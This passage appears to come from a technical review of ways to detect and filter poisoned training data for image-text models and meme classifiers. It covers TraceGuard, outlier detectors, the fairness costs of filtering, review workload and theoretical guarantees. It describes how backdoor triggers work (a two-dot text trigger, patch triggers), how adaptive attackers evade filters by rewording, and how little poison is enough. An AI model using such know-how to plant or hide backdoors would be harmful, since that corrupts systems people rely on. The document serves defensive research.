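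Poison was not always easier to find when more of the data was poisoned. For Concept-Guided Backdoor, recall fell from 100% to 3.4% when the poisoning rate rose from 10% to 20%. For TokenSwap at a rate of 25%, TraceGuard found all the poison but also removed a third of the clean data.

Li and colleagues then tested attackers who knew how TraceGuard works. Rewording the text left recall at 100% for BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav but reduced it from 100% to 12.67% for Text-Guided Backdoor. The reworded Text-Guided Backdoor attack succeeded 33.9% of the time without a filter and 16.5% after filtering. These are averages over three training runs, and the results varied considerably between runs. Changing the pictures in BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav made both attacks succeed less than 10% of the time even without a filter.

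When a dataset contained several attacks, TraceGuard could find some and miss others. In a mixture of patch poisoning and BadCLIP++, it found all of the BadCLIP++ examples but only 4.7% of the patched ones. With two more attacks in the mixture, it found most of the patched examples but less than 1% of the BadCLIP++ examples. TraceGuard selects a single set of examples to remove and doesn't merge alternative sets, so it can miss one pattern when it selects another. It also has no reliable way to avoid removing examples from a clean dataset.

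### Choosing a search for the two-dot trigger

Li and colleagues did not test memes or Meme Trojan. It is unclear from the stress tests whether TraceGuard would detect Meme Trojan at its poison rate of 1%, because TraceGuard found some attacks below that rate and missed others above it. The design of TraceGuard's features is a bigger concern.

Adding two dots to a meme hardly changes its meaning, so its picture and text neighbours would probably stay much the same. Deleting the dots would also barely change how well its text matches its neighbours' text. Text-span frequency might not help either, because a longer phrase or other punctuation in the meme could be more common than the dots. TraceGuard can find every example that contains a rare span, but only once its provisional set includes enough of them.

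None of the six features directly measures whether a text span predicts a label. A developer could add the label to each meme's text, but "non-hateful" would then appear in about 62% of the dataset whether or not there was an attack. Counting how often each word appears with each label would measure the association directly and take very little computing time for 8,500 memes.

These counts are therefore a better way to start looking for this trigger, as long as the developer counts exact punctuation and checks moderately high z-scores. If the attacker had added the dots only to the picture, the developer would have to count them in the text that software extracts from it.

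## What filters remove when little or nothing is poisoned

A developer who runs one of these filters usually doesn't know whether the dataset is poisoned. If it contains no poison, everything the filter removes is clean, and if it contains only a little, most of what the filter removes is still clean. Some of these removals improve the dataset, because outlier detectors also find broken pictures and accidental triggers. Others discard useful examples, and the filter removes more from some sources and groups of people than from others.

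### Broken links and birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also applied their outlier detection to CC3M without adding any poison. They ranked the images by DAO score, using embeddings from their own CLIP model, and inspected the top-ranked ones by hand.

Some of the pictures were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available". The original pictures had disappeared from the web, so the captions still in the dataset no longer matched their images. Huang and colleagues think such pairs explain why discarding a tenth of CC3M barely changed the model's accuracy. Removing an unpoisoned pair like this counts as a false positive, although the dataset is better without it.

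They also noticed 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the dataset, with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". A patch trigger can work on CLIP when only 0.01% of the data is poisoned, so they suspected that the cake had become a backdoor by accident. A random batch of 2,048 pictures would contain fewer than one of the cake pictures on average (own arithmetic), which may be why they looked isolated despite having hundreds of near-copies. A CLIP-score filter would probably keep them, because the caption describes the picture correctly.

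To test their suspicion, Huang and colleagues tried to reconstruct a trigger from trained models. Their program pastes a pattern Δ onto a picture *x* through a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

*x*′ = *m* Δ + (1 − *m*) *x*

It adjusts the pattern and the mask over 250 steps to move the altered picture's embedding towards the cake caption's. Penalties keep the mask small and both the mask and the pattern smooth. The researchers then pasted the result onto ImageNet test pictures and had the model choose between the usual ImageNet classes and the cake caption. Huang and colleagues describe the caption on their project page as an additional class.

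The paper's own model, trained on CC3M, matched 92.4% of the pictures to the cake caption. A public OpenCLIP model, trained on the larger CC12M collection, matched 98.9%. The paper counts the cake pictures only in CC3M, so it doesn't show how many the second model was trained on.

A strong pattern might push pictures towards any caption, whether or not the model has a backdoor. To check this, the researchers repeated the procedure twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target, and the resulting patterns worked on only 45.4% and 13.1% of pictures. But the comparison wasn't fair, because the shark patterns started from random values, while the cake pattern started from a picture of one of the cakes, with the mask fully open. Even a model without a backdoor might match a picture with a cake pasted onto it to a caption about a cake. The shark also had to compete with other sharks among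 the ImageNet classes.

The cake is therefore a plausible but unproven accidental backdoor. A better test would be to train a model without the 798 pictures and see whether the pattern still works, but the paper doesn't report one. The finding is still good evidence for combining a filter with human inspection. Someone reading random pairs would have needed to look at about 8,600 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the cakes (own arithmetic), and a single cake would not have looked suspicious.

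### TraceGuard on clean datasets

Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on data with no added poison. They used samples from CC3M and from the training and validation sets of COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They also used a mixture with equal numbers of examples from these three sources and CIRR, an image-search dataset.

| Clean dataset | Share removed when filtered alone | Share removed when part of the mixture |
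|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| COCO, training part | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR | not tested | 25.8% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.0% |

CC3M lost about eight times as much of its data when filtered in the mixture as when filtered alone. TraceGuard ranks each example against the rest of the dataset, so an example that looks normal among web captions can look odd next to COCO's more uniform ones. Filtering reduced CC3M's share of the mixture from 25% to about 18% and raised the combined share of the two COCO parts from 50% to about 58% (own arithmetic). Developers who combine sources could avoid some of this by filtering each one separately, though a trigger spread thinly across the sources might then be harder to find.

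TraceGuard always removes some data, even from a clean dataset. If no cut-off meets its conditions, it uses the smallest one, which selects the top 1%. The amount it removes is also a poor indicator of whether the data is poisoned. It removed 5% of the clean CC3M sample and about 5% of a CC3M sample with 0.5% patch poison, where it found every poisoned pair (own arithmetic).

Requiring several warning signs at once didn't prevent these mistakes. In the clean CC3M sample, TraceGuard removed 43.5% of the examples that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of its six features. An unusual caption can affect several features at once because most of them use the same embeddings and neighbours.

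### Which people and places lose the most data

The most detailed evidence on unequal removal comes from CLIP-score filters that developers use to improve data quality. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited one such filter in *Who's in and who's out?*, using CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web. The filter, part of the DataComp benchmark for building training sets, keeps only the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

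The filter excluded data associated with LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates. It was more likely to keep data related to Western countries than to non-Western ones, and it kept stock photographs and data from US and British news sites at much higher rates than average. Some of the groups it excluded most often were already rare in the unfiltered data, and filtering made them rarer. The researchers inferred these characteristics from the pictures, texts and websites, so some people may be in the wrong group.

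*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) measures how this kind of filtering affects a model. In one test, models learn from ten examples per country to tell where a photograph was taken. Models trained on CLIP-filtered data made more errors than the baseline in all five settings, by 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points. In the setting with the largest gap, the error rate was 78.2% with filtering and 68.9% without. In that same setting, however, filtering reduced the score for what the paper calls representation bias from 31.0 to 14.1.

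Language filters can have similar effects. *FineVision* (2025), which presents an open dataset for training models on images and text, cites 2024 work by Pouget and colleagues on keeping only English image-text pairs. This filter reduced models' cultural understanding and their performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups. It also raised scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries, so a developer who checked only those benchmarks would conclude that the filter had helped.

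Non-English data can also improve general performance, though not on every task. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that Nguyen and colleagues (2024) significantly improved classification by translating captions from other languages into English and adding them to the training data. However, the resulting model did worse on the 2026 paper's own reasoning tests than one trained only on originally English captions.

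These studies examined quality and language filters, some of which remove far more data than a poison filter would. None measured whose data is lost when a developer removes the top 5% or 10% of outliers. This could plausibly remove a disproportionate share of examples in rare languages or on rare subjects, because they have fewer close neighbours in embedding space. SLOF and DAO partly correct for this by comparing an example with its neighbours, but they can't do so when the nearest neighbours are about unrelated subjects.

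Filters built from the suspect data itself could have a related problem. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that a model tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned. It suggests filtering some subgroups more strictly than others to preserve diversity. An attacker would then have a reason to hide poison in a subgroup with lenient filtering.

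For memes, checking labels may be riskier than looking for outliers. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which hate-speech detectors were more likely to classify text written by African Americans as offensive. If a developer used such a detector to find hateful memes mislabelled "non-hateful", it would wrongly flag more of these writers' harmless memes. Removing those memes would leave the classifier with fewer harmless examples of their language, which could worsen its own errors.

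### How much of what a filter removes is poisoned

If *r* is the poison rate, *R* the poison recall and *F* the false positive rate, then the poisoned share of everything a filter removes is

*r* *R* / ( *r* *R* + (1 − *r*) *F* )

CASCADE, the filter that compares each caption with a predicted one, was tested on data in which 0.5% of pairs were poisoned. When its cut-off was low enough to catch all the poison, it also flagged 5.79% of clean pairs on average. At those rates, filtering one million pairs would remove 5,000 poisoned pairs and about 57,600 clean ones, so about 8% of the removed pairs would be poisoned.

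The table shows how this share changes with the poison rate. The last column uses a false positive rate of 0.25%, which SLOF achieved for a patch trigger while catching 95% of the poison. For simplicity, the figures assume full recall and a false positive rate that does not change with the poison rate (own arithmetic).

| Poison rate | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed at 5.79% | Poisoned share of removals at 5.79% | Poisoned share of removals at 0.25% |
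|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 55,005 | 48% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 57,611 | 8% | 67% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 57,894 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 0 | 0 | 57,900 | 0 | 0 |

At least half of the pairs a filter removes will be poisoned only if its false positive rate is no higher than roughly the poison rate. Some filters meet this condition when the trigger is conspicuous. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with a blended-in picture as the trigger, SLOF caught 95% of the poison and flagged 0.03% of the clean pairs. The poison rate was 0.1%, so about three quarters of the flagged pairs were poisoned (own arithmetic).

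Most datasets may contain no poison. Suppose one in every 100 datasets of a million pairs has a poison rate of 0.5%, the rest have none, and a developer runs the first filter on all of them. Less than 0.1% of the removed pairs would be poisoned (own arithmetic). Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof that the data's contributor was malicious, and at these rates that accusation would almost always be wrong.

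The Facebook memes have a higher poison rate, with 85 poisoned examples among 8,500. A filter with TraceGuard's average recall (98.4%) and false positive rate (5.4%) would flag about 536 memes, 84 of them poisoned. One person could review all the flagged memes in about 4.5 hours at 30 seconds each (own arithmetic).

Nobody has measured these rates on memes, and TraceGuard's features seem poorly suited to a trigger of two dots, so the figures show what a filter with these rates would achieve and don't predict how TraceGuard would perform. Flagging 536 memes also wouldn't show that there was an attack. If the meme set were clean and TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of it, as it did with the separate clean collections, it would flag 425 to 850 memes.

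### Removing, reviewing or relabelling the flagged examples

A developer can delete everything the filter flags, have people review it and restore what looks clean, or keep it all but have people relabel it. The next table compares these options for the 536 flagged memes (own arithmetic). It assumes that 38% of the poisoned memes are mislabelled and that reviewers perform like the inspectors in the study by Zeng and colleagues. Those inspectors caught about 92% of wrong labels but at most 14% of poisoned pictures with correct labels, and they wrongly flagged 9% of clean pictures. The table also assumes that reviewers who relabel memes change a label whenever the inspectors would have flagged it as wrong.

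| Response | Reading time | Effect on clean memes | Poisoned memes left in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything flagged | None | About 450 lost | 1 |
| Review and restore | 4.5 hours | About 41 lost | 49, nearly all of them correctly labelled |
| Relabel | 4.5 hours | None lost, but about 41 get a wrong label | 85, of which about 29 are now labelled hateful |

Review restores about 410 clean memes but also 48 poisoned ones, which might be enough to keep the backdoor working. In one of TraceGuard's tests, about 78 missed examples out of 900 were enough for an attack to keep working.

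Relabelling the flagged memes would weaken the link between trigger and label, much as relabelling the whole dataset would, unless the poison is purely clean-label. For CLIP's training data, people would have to write new captions, which takes longer than checking a label. Even reviewing the 62,600 flagged pairs from a dataset of one million would take about 520 hours (own arithmetic).

Deletion is the simplest option if the lost data doesn't matter much. When Huang and colleagues removed a tenth of CC3M, at least 99% of what they removed was clean (own arithmetic). Average accuracy across seven picture collections changed by between −1.1 and +1.0 percentage points when they used the models without further training. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' embeddings. In one of those eight comparisons, accuracy on food pictures fell from 54.4% to 47.1%, which an average over all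 the collections partly hides. Without the extra training, the same model recognised food slightly better after filtering, so it is unclear whether the filter removed useful food pictures.

*FineVision*, however, found that training on the full dataset gave better results than any of the filters it tested, which were based on a model's ratings of data quality. Deleting clean memes could be particularly harmful in the Facebook set, where pairs of memes share a text but have opposite labels. If a filter removed the harmless meme from a pair, the classifier would lose the example that discourages it from judging by the text alone.

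An experiment by Li and colleagues shows what perfect reviewers could gain. The researchers knew which examples were poisoned, so they deleted only the poison that TraceGuard had found and put back every clean example it had removed, as a perfect reviewer would.

| Attack | Attack success, everything flagged deleted | Attack success, perfect review | Clean accuracy, everything flagged deleted | Clean accuracy, perfect review |
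|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowcast | 0.2% | 0.2% | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| MP-Nav | 0.8% | 0.2% | 74.5% | 69.7% |
| TokenSwap | 6.3% | 6.5% | 93.9% | 93.9% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 91.7% | 79.0% | 81.6% | 85.0% |

Restoring the clean examples improved accuracy in only one of the four cases. For Shadowcast and MP-Nav, two attacks on models that answer questions about pictures, accuracy fell from about 90% and 88% before filtering to around 70%, even when no clean example was lost. Removing the poisoned examples therefore caused the drop, perhaps because they also contained something useful for the task. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

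Reviewers may be more useful for finding what the flagged memes have in common than for judging each one. About one in six of the 536 flagged memes is poisoned, compared with one in 100 in the whole dataset. A reviewer could read 50 flagged memes in 25 minutes and would see about eight poisoned ones, but would need to read about 800 randomly chosen memes to see as many (own arithmetic). A reviewer who noticed the same odd ending in eight "non-hateful" memes could then search the full dataset for it and find any poisoned memes the filter missed.

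The same approach works for larger datasets. A random sample of 300 from the 62,600 flagged pairs would contain about 24 poisoned ones and take two and a half hours to read. But if the reader found nothing suspicious, it still wouldn't be safe to restore the rest. Even a reader who could recognise every poisoned pair might find none in the sample when up to about 1% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. That is roughly 600 pairs, or 0.06% of the dataset (own arithmetic). Carlini and Terzis needed to poison only 0.01% of a dataset to implant a backdoor in CLIP.

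## What theory says a filter can guarantee

Experiments test filters against known attacks, but an attacker can always try a new one, so a guarantee would have to cover untried attacks too. Theorists have proved some such guarantees, but all of them depend on assumptions that a developer of a meme classifier would struggle to meet.

### Limiting the damage after outlier removal

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a limit on how much harm any attacker could do to a classifier after outlier removal. In their model, the attacker sees all *n* clean examples, knows how the filter works, and adds *εn* poisoned examples. The defender removes every example outside a "feasible set" *F* and trains on the rest. The argument has five steps:

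1. If the dataset is large and the model doesn't overfit, its average loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training examples.
2. Loss is never negative, so including the poison that survives the filter can only raise the total. The total is therefore an upper limit on the clean part.
3. The filter also removes some clean examples. If this hardly changes the model, the calculation can treat them as still present.
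4. Training chooses the model with the lowest total loss. Any other model *θ* has at least as high a total, so its loss is also an upper limit.
5. For a fixed model, the worst attack puts every poisoned example at the point in the feasible set where the loss is highest.

The limit is therefore

*U*(*θ*) = *L*(*θ*) + *ε* max ℓ(*θ*; *x*, *y*)

where *L*(*θ*) is the average loss on the clean examples and the maximum runs over every example (*x*, *y*) in *F*. If some model has an average clean loss of 0.05 and the worst example that could pass the filter has a loss of 2, then 3% poison can raise the loss to at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11 (own example). The first and third steps are approximations, so the limit holds only if both are accurate.

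Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to a filter that removes examples too far from the centre of their class. They first assumed that the filter uses the true centres. On two image tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 and distinguishing dogs from fish, they certified error rates of at most 7% and 10% with 30% added poison. Film reviews were much easier to attack. Adding 3% poison, or 750 reviews to a set of 25,000 (own arithmetic), raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 different words, many of them irrelevant to the task, which gave the attacker many ways to build harmful examples that passed the filter.

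A real filter has to estimate the centres from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the attacker could shift these estimates and raise the error rate on digits from 1% to 40%. Both picture tasks were still safe with 5% poison or less. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) shows more generally that outlier filters can fail against attackers who anticipate them.

### Why the limit doesn't protect a deep multimodal model

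The calculation requires a convex loss, which means that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution when a better one exists. Deep networks don't have this property, and Steinhardt and colleagues warn that an attacker could therefore steer training towards a bad solution. A developer could avoid the problem by training only a linear output layer on top of fixed picture and text encoders. The dog-and-fish classifier was trained this way, using features from an existing image network.

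Even then, the limit would not cover backdoors, because it applies to the average loss on ordinary inputs, which a backdoor can leave almost unchanged. Calculating the limit also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage rather than to certify a finished model.

Later work certifies the training process instead of the filter. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) calculates the range of parameters that training could produce if an attacker changed a limited number of examples. The method works for neural networks and for any attacker goal. Its certificates are sound but may be incomplete, so it can fail to certify a safe model. Research on certificates continued with *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) and, for backdoors, *A Certified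 Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

Another approach (Levine and Feizi, 2021) splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a model on each and uses the label that gets the most votes. An attacker who changes 85 memes can affect at most 85 models, so the result is certain to stay the same only if the winning label leads by more than 170 votes. That takes at least 171 models, each trained on only about 50 of the Facebook memes (own arithmetic). Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues say in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that such methods significantly reduce accuracy and can certify models only against very few poisoned examples.

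### When filtering and robust training are equivalent

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, asked whether a developer needs to find the poison or could instead train a classifier that ignores triggers. They use "patch" to mean a change to an input that leaves its correct label the same. A classifier's robust loss is the share of examples it gets wrong either unpatched or after at least one permitted patch. The goal of robust training is to find the classifier with the lowest robust loss.

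They proved that filtering and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent, so a method for one can be turned into a method for the other. The proof requires several conditions:

- The developer knows the whole set of patches the attacker might use.
- Some classifier of the chosen type labels every clean example correctly, with or without a patch.
- The robust loss has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly a type of model can fit arbitrary labels, and there are enough clean examples for that dimension.
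- Every poisoned example has a wrong label.
- At most a third of the data is poisoned when turning a filter into a classifier, and at most a sixth when turning a classifier into a filter. The target error is at most 10%.

A developer can turn a filter into a classifier by filtering the data and then training robustly on what remains. If the filter kept nearly all the clean examples and some classifier has low robust loss on the remaining data, the trained classifier will also do well on new data.

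In the other direction, the developer starts with a robust learning method that tolerates twice the actual share of poison:

1. Train robustly on the whole dataset. If the robust loss is already low, keep everything.
2. Otherwise, split the data at random into two halves and use the learning method on each.
3. Run each classifier on the half it wasn't trained on.
4. Remove every example whose label disagrees with the classifier's answer.

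A classifier that is robust to the trigger gives a poisoned example its correct label, which exposes the wrong label in the dataset. Splitting the data prevents a classifier from being used to check examples it may have memorised.

If a developer knew that the trigger might be punctuation at the end of a meme's text, robust training would require the classifier to recognise each hateful meme even with two dots added. The Facebook set would contain about 3,160 correctly labelled hateful memes and only 32 mislabelled ones with dots (own arithmetic), so the classifier would be unlikely to learn the backdoor. The first step might therefore keep the whole dataset, including the poison. This is safe only if the developer uses the robustly trained classifier. The proof does not cover filtering the data and then training in the ordinary way.

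A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to allow for many possible changes to both picture and text. Small changes can turn a hateful meme into a harmless one, as the benign confounders in the Facebook set do, so the permitted set can't include every small edit. Existing detectors are also too inaccurate for the proof. VisualBERT misclassified about 34% of the Facebook test memes. At the same error rate on the unseen half of the training data, the fourth step would remove about 2,900 clean memes (own arithmetic).

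Manoj and Blum also worked out when a backdoor is possible. Their "memorization capacity" is the number of unusual groups of inputs that a type of model can label arbitrarily without changing its answers on normal data. Within their framework, an attack can succeed only if this capacity, measured on patched inputs, is at least one. For instance, a linear classifier can give any weight to a word that never occurs in clean texts without affecting its answers on those texts. The number of poisoned examples their proof requires doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. This fits the experiments in which a nearly fixed number was enough.

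Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in these models. The attacker doesn't need to know the individual training examples. If such an attack worked on memes, a filter would have to find every poisoned example, and inspecting a random sample would almost never help.

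The result doesn't show that such an example would escape a filter. In the proof for linear classifiers, the required size of the poisoned example grows with the training set, so it could be an extreme outlier. Ordinary pictures also have a limited range of pixel values. Peinemann and colleagues report that much smaller examples worked in experiments, but did not study whether anomaly detection would catch them.

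### Two identical meme datasets

Suppose two developers each download 8,500 memes. In the first dataset, 85 harmless memes come from a forum whose members like to end their captions with two dots. In the second, an attacker has added two dots to 85 harmless memes. All the labels are correct, and the two datasets are identical, file for file.

A filter that uses only the files must treat both datasets the same way. If it removes 80% of the memes with dots, it removes 80% of the poison in the second dataset but also 80% of the clean memes with dots in the first. A better algorithm can't change this, because a developer could tell the datasets apart only with outside information, such as copies of the original memes (own example).

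This is an extreme case of Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. In one experiment, they pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures with hats as cats. They also found a trigger in the unaltered dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make the model answer "tennis ball".

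Filtering can still be useful despite this argument. A classifier trained on either meme dataset would learn to associate dots with harmlessness, and an attacker who discovered the association could exploit it. A developer may therefore want to weaken the association whether or not anyone planted it, as with the birthday-cake pictures in CC3M. A filter can find such a pattern but can't prove that someone put it there deliberately.

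Every filter with a guarantee or a good record therefore relies on an assumption. CASCADE's conformal guarantee requires a reference group of poisoned pairs, and TraceGuard's influence argument gives a usable filter only if shared patterns appear in CLIP embeddings. Many outlier detectors assume that poisoned and clean data separate in embedding space. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) found that this holds for many existing attacks but not for attacks designed to prevent the separation.

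Later theory has mostly confirmed the need for assumptions. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) similarly proves that, for control systems built from recorded measurements, any detector that accepts some clean dataset must also accept some poisoned one, even if the defender knows the maximum number of corrupted channels. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), which concerns altered models instead of training data, finds that defence is impossible unless the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger.

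*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a detection test that starts with some clean data. The researchers don't know how much clean data is necessary, and they did not rule out that poisoned examples could have the same distribution as clean ones.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature found in the same number of examples. For a feature *φ*, let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly *k* other examples with it are in the training set. A higher output means that the model favours the example's given label more. The feature's strength is

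*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

or the effect of adding one more example. In a successful attack, *g* is low when there is no poison and high when all of it is present, so the strength must be high somewhere in between. This doesn't prove that the trigger is stronger than every natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

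To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the dataset and calculated how each training example affected the models' output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another. If the assumption holds and the estimates are accurate enough, the group of the right size with the strongest reinforcement consists of exactly the poisoned examples. But finding that group takes too long in practice, and the developer doesn't know its size, so their program uses an approximate search that the proof doesn't cover.

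The experiments covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures, some using wrong labels and others correct ones. After filtering and retraining, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was between 83% and 85%, compared with 11% to 76% without a defence. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival filter from 2021, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, gave higher accuracy on pictures with the trigger in six of the eight tests.

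The strongest-feature assumption initially failed in one test with 5% poison. Random halves of the dataset already contained so many poisoned pictures that adding another had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The AUC for separating poisoned from clean pictures by estimated strength was 0.609. It rose to 0.993 when the researchers trained on random 30% samples instead of halves. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which a developer wouldn't know.

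The two-dot trigger might fail for a different reason. In the Facebook set, 53 of the 85 poisoned memes would have correct labels, and a classifier could recognise many of them as harmless without the dots. As an invented example, suppose the backdoor raises the probability of the given label from 0.2 to 0.9 for the 32 mislabelled memes, but only from 0.8 to 0.95 for the others. The average increase is 0.36. If a rare but harmless meme format with 85 examples raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, an increase of 0.45, the filter would rank that format above the poison.

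Removing those harmless memes would lower accuracy and leave the backdoor in place. A trigger can work often enough for an attacker without being the strongest in the dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test text or multimodal data, so we don't know how often this would happen with memes. Computing time is another obstacle, since training 100,000 small meme classifiers at one minute each would take about 69 days on one processor (own arithmetic).

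### Relearning a trigger from known examples

Theory is more encouraging when a developer already has examples of the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, its trigger rule cannot be so complicated that no defender could work it out. The attacker's training procedure must learn the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many examples, each marked as containing the trigger or not, could learn it by running the same procedure.

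In experiments on four language models, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed. This matters most for triggers such as writing style, which people may find hard to describe even after seeing several poisoned texts. If the trigger were two dots, an inspector who spotted the pattern could write down the rule.

The proof doesn't cover how to find the first examples or detect that a backdoor exists. Kaneko expects defenders to get examples from people who deliberately test a model for faults, or from investigations after an attack. A developer cleaning a downloaded dataset before training usually has neither source.
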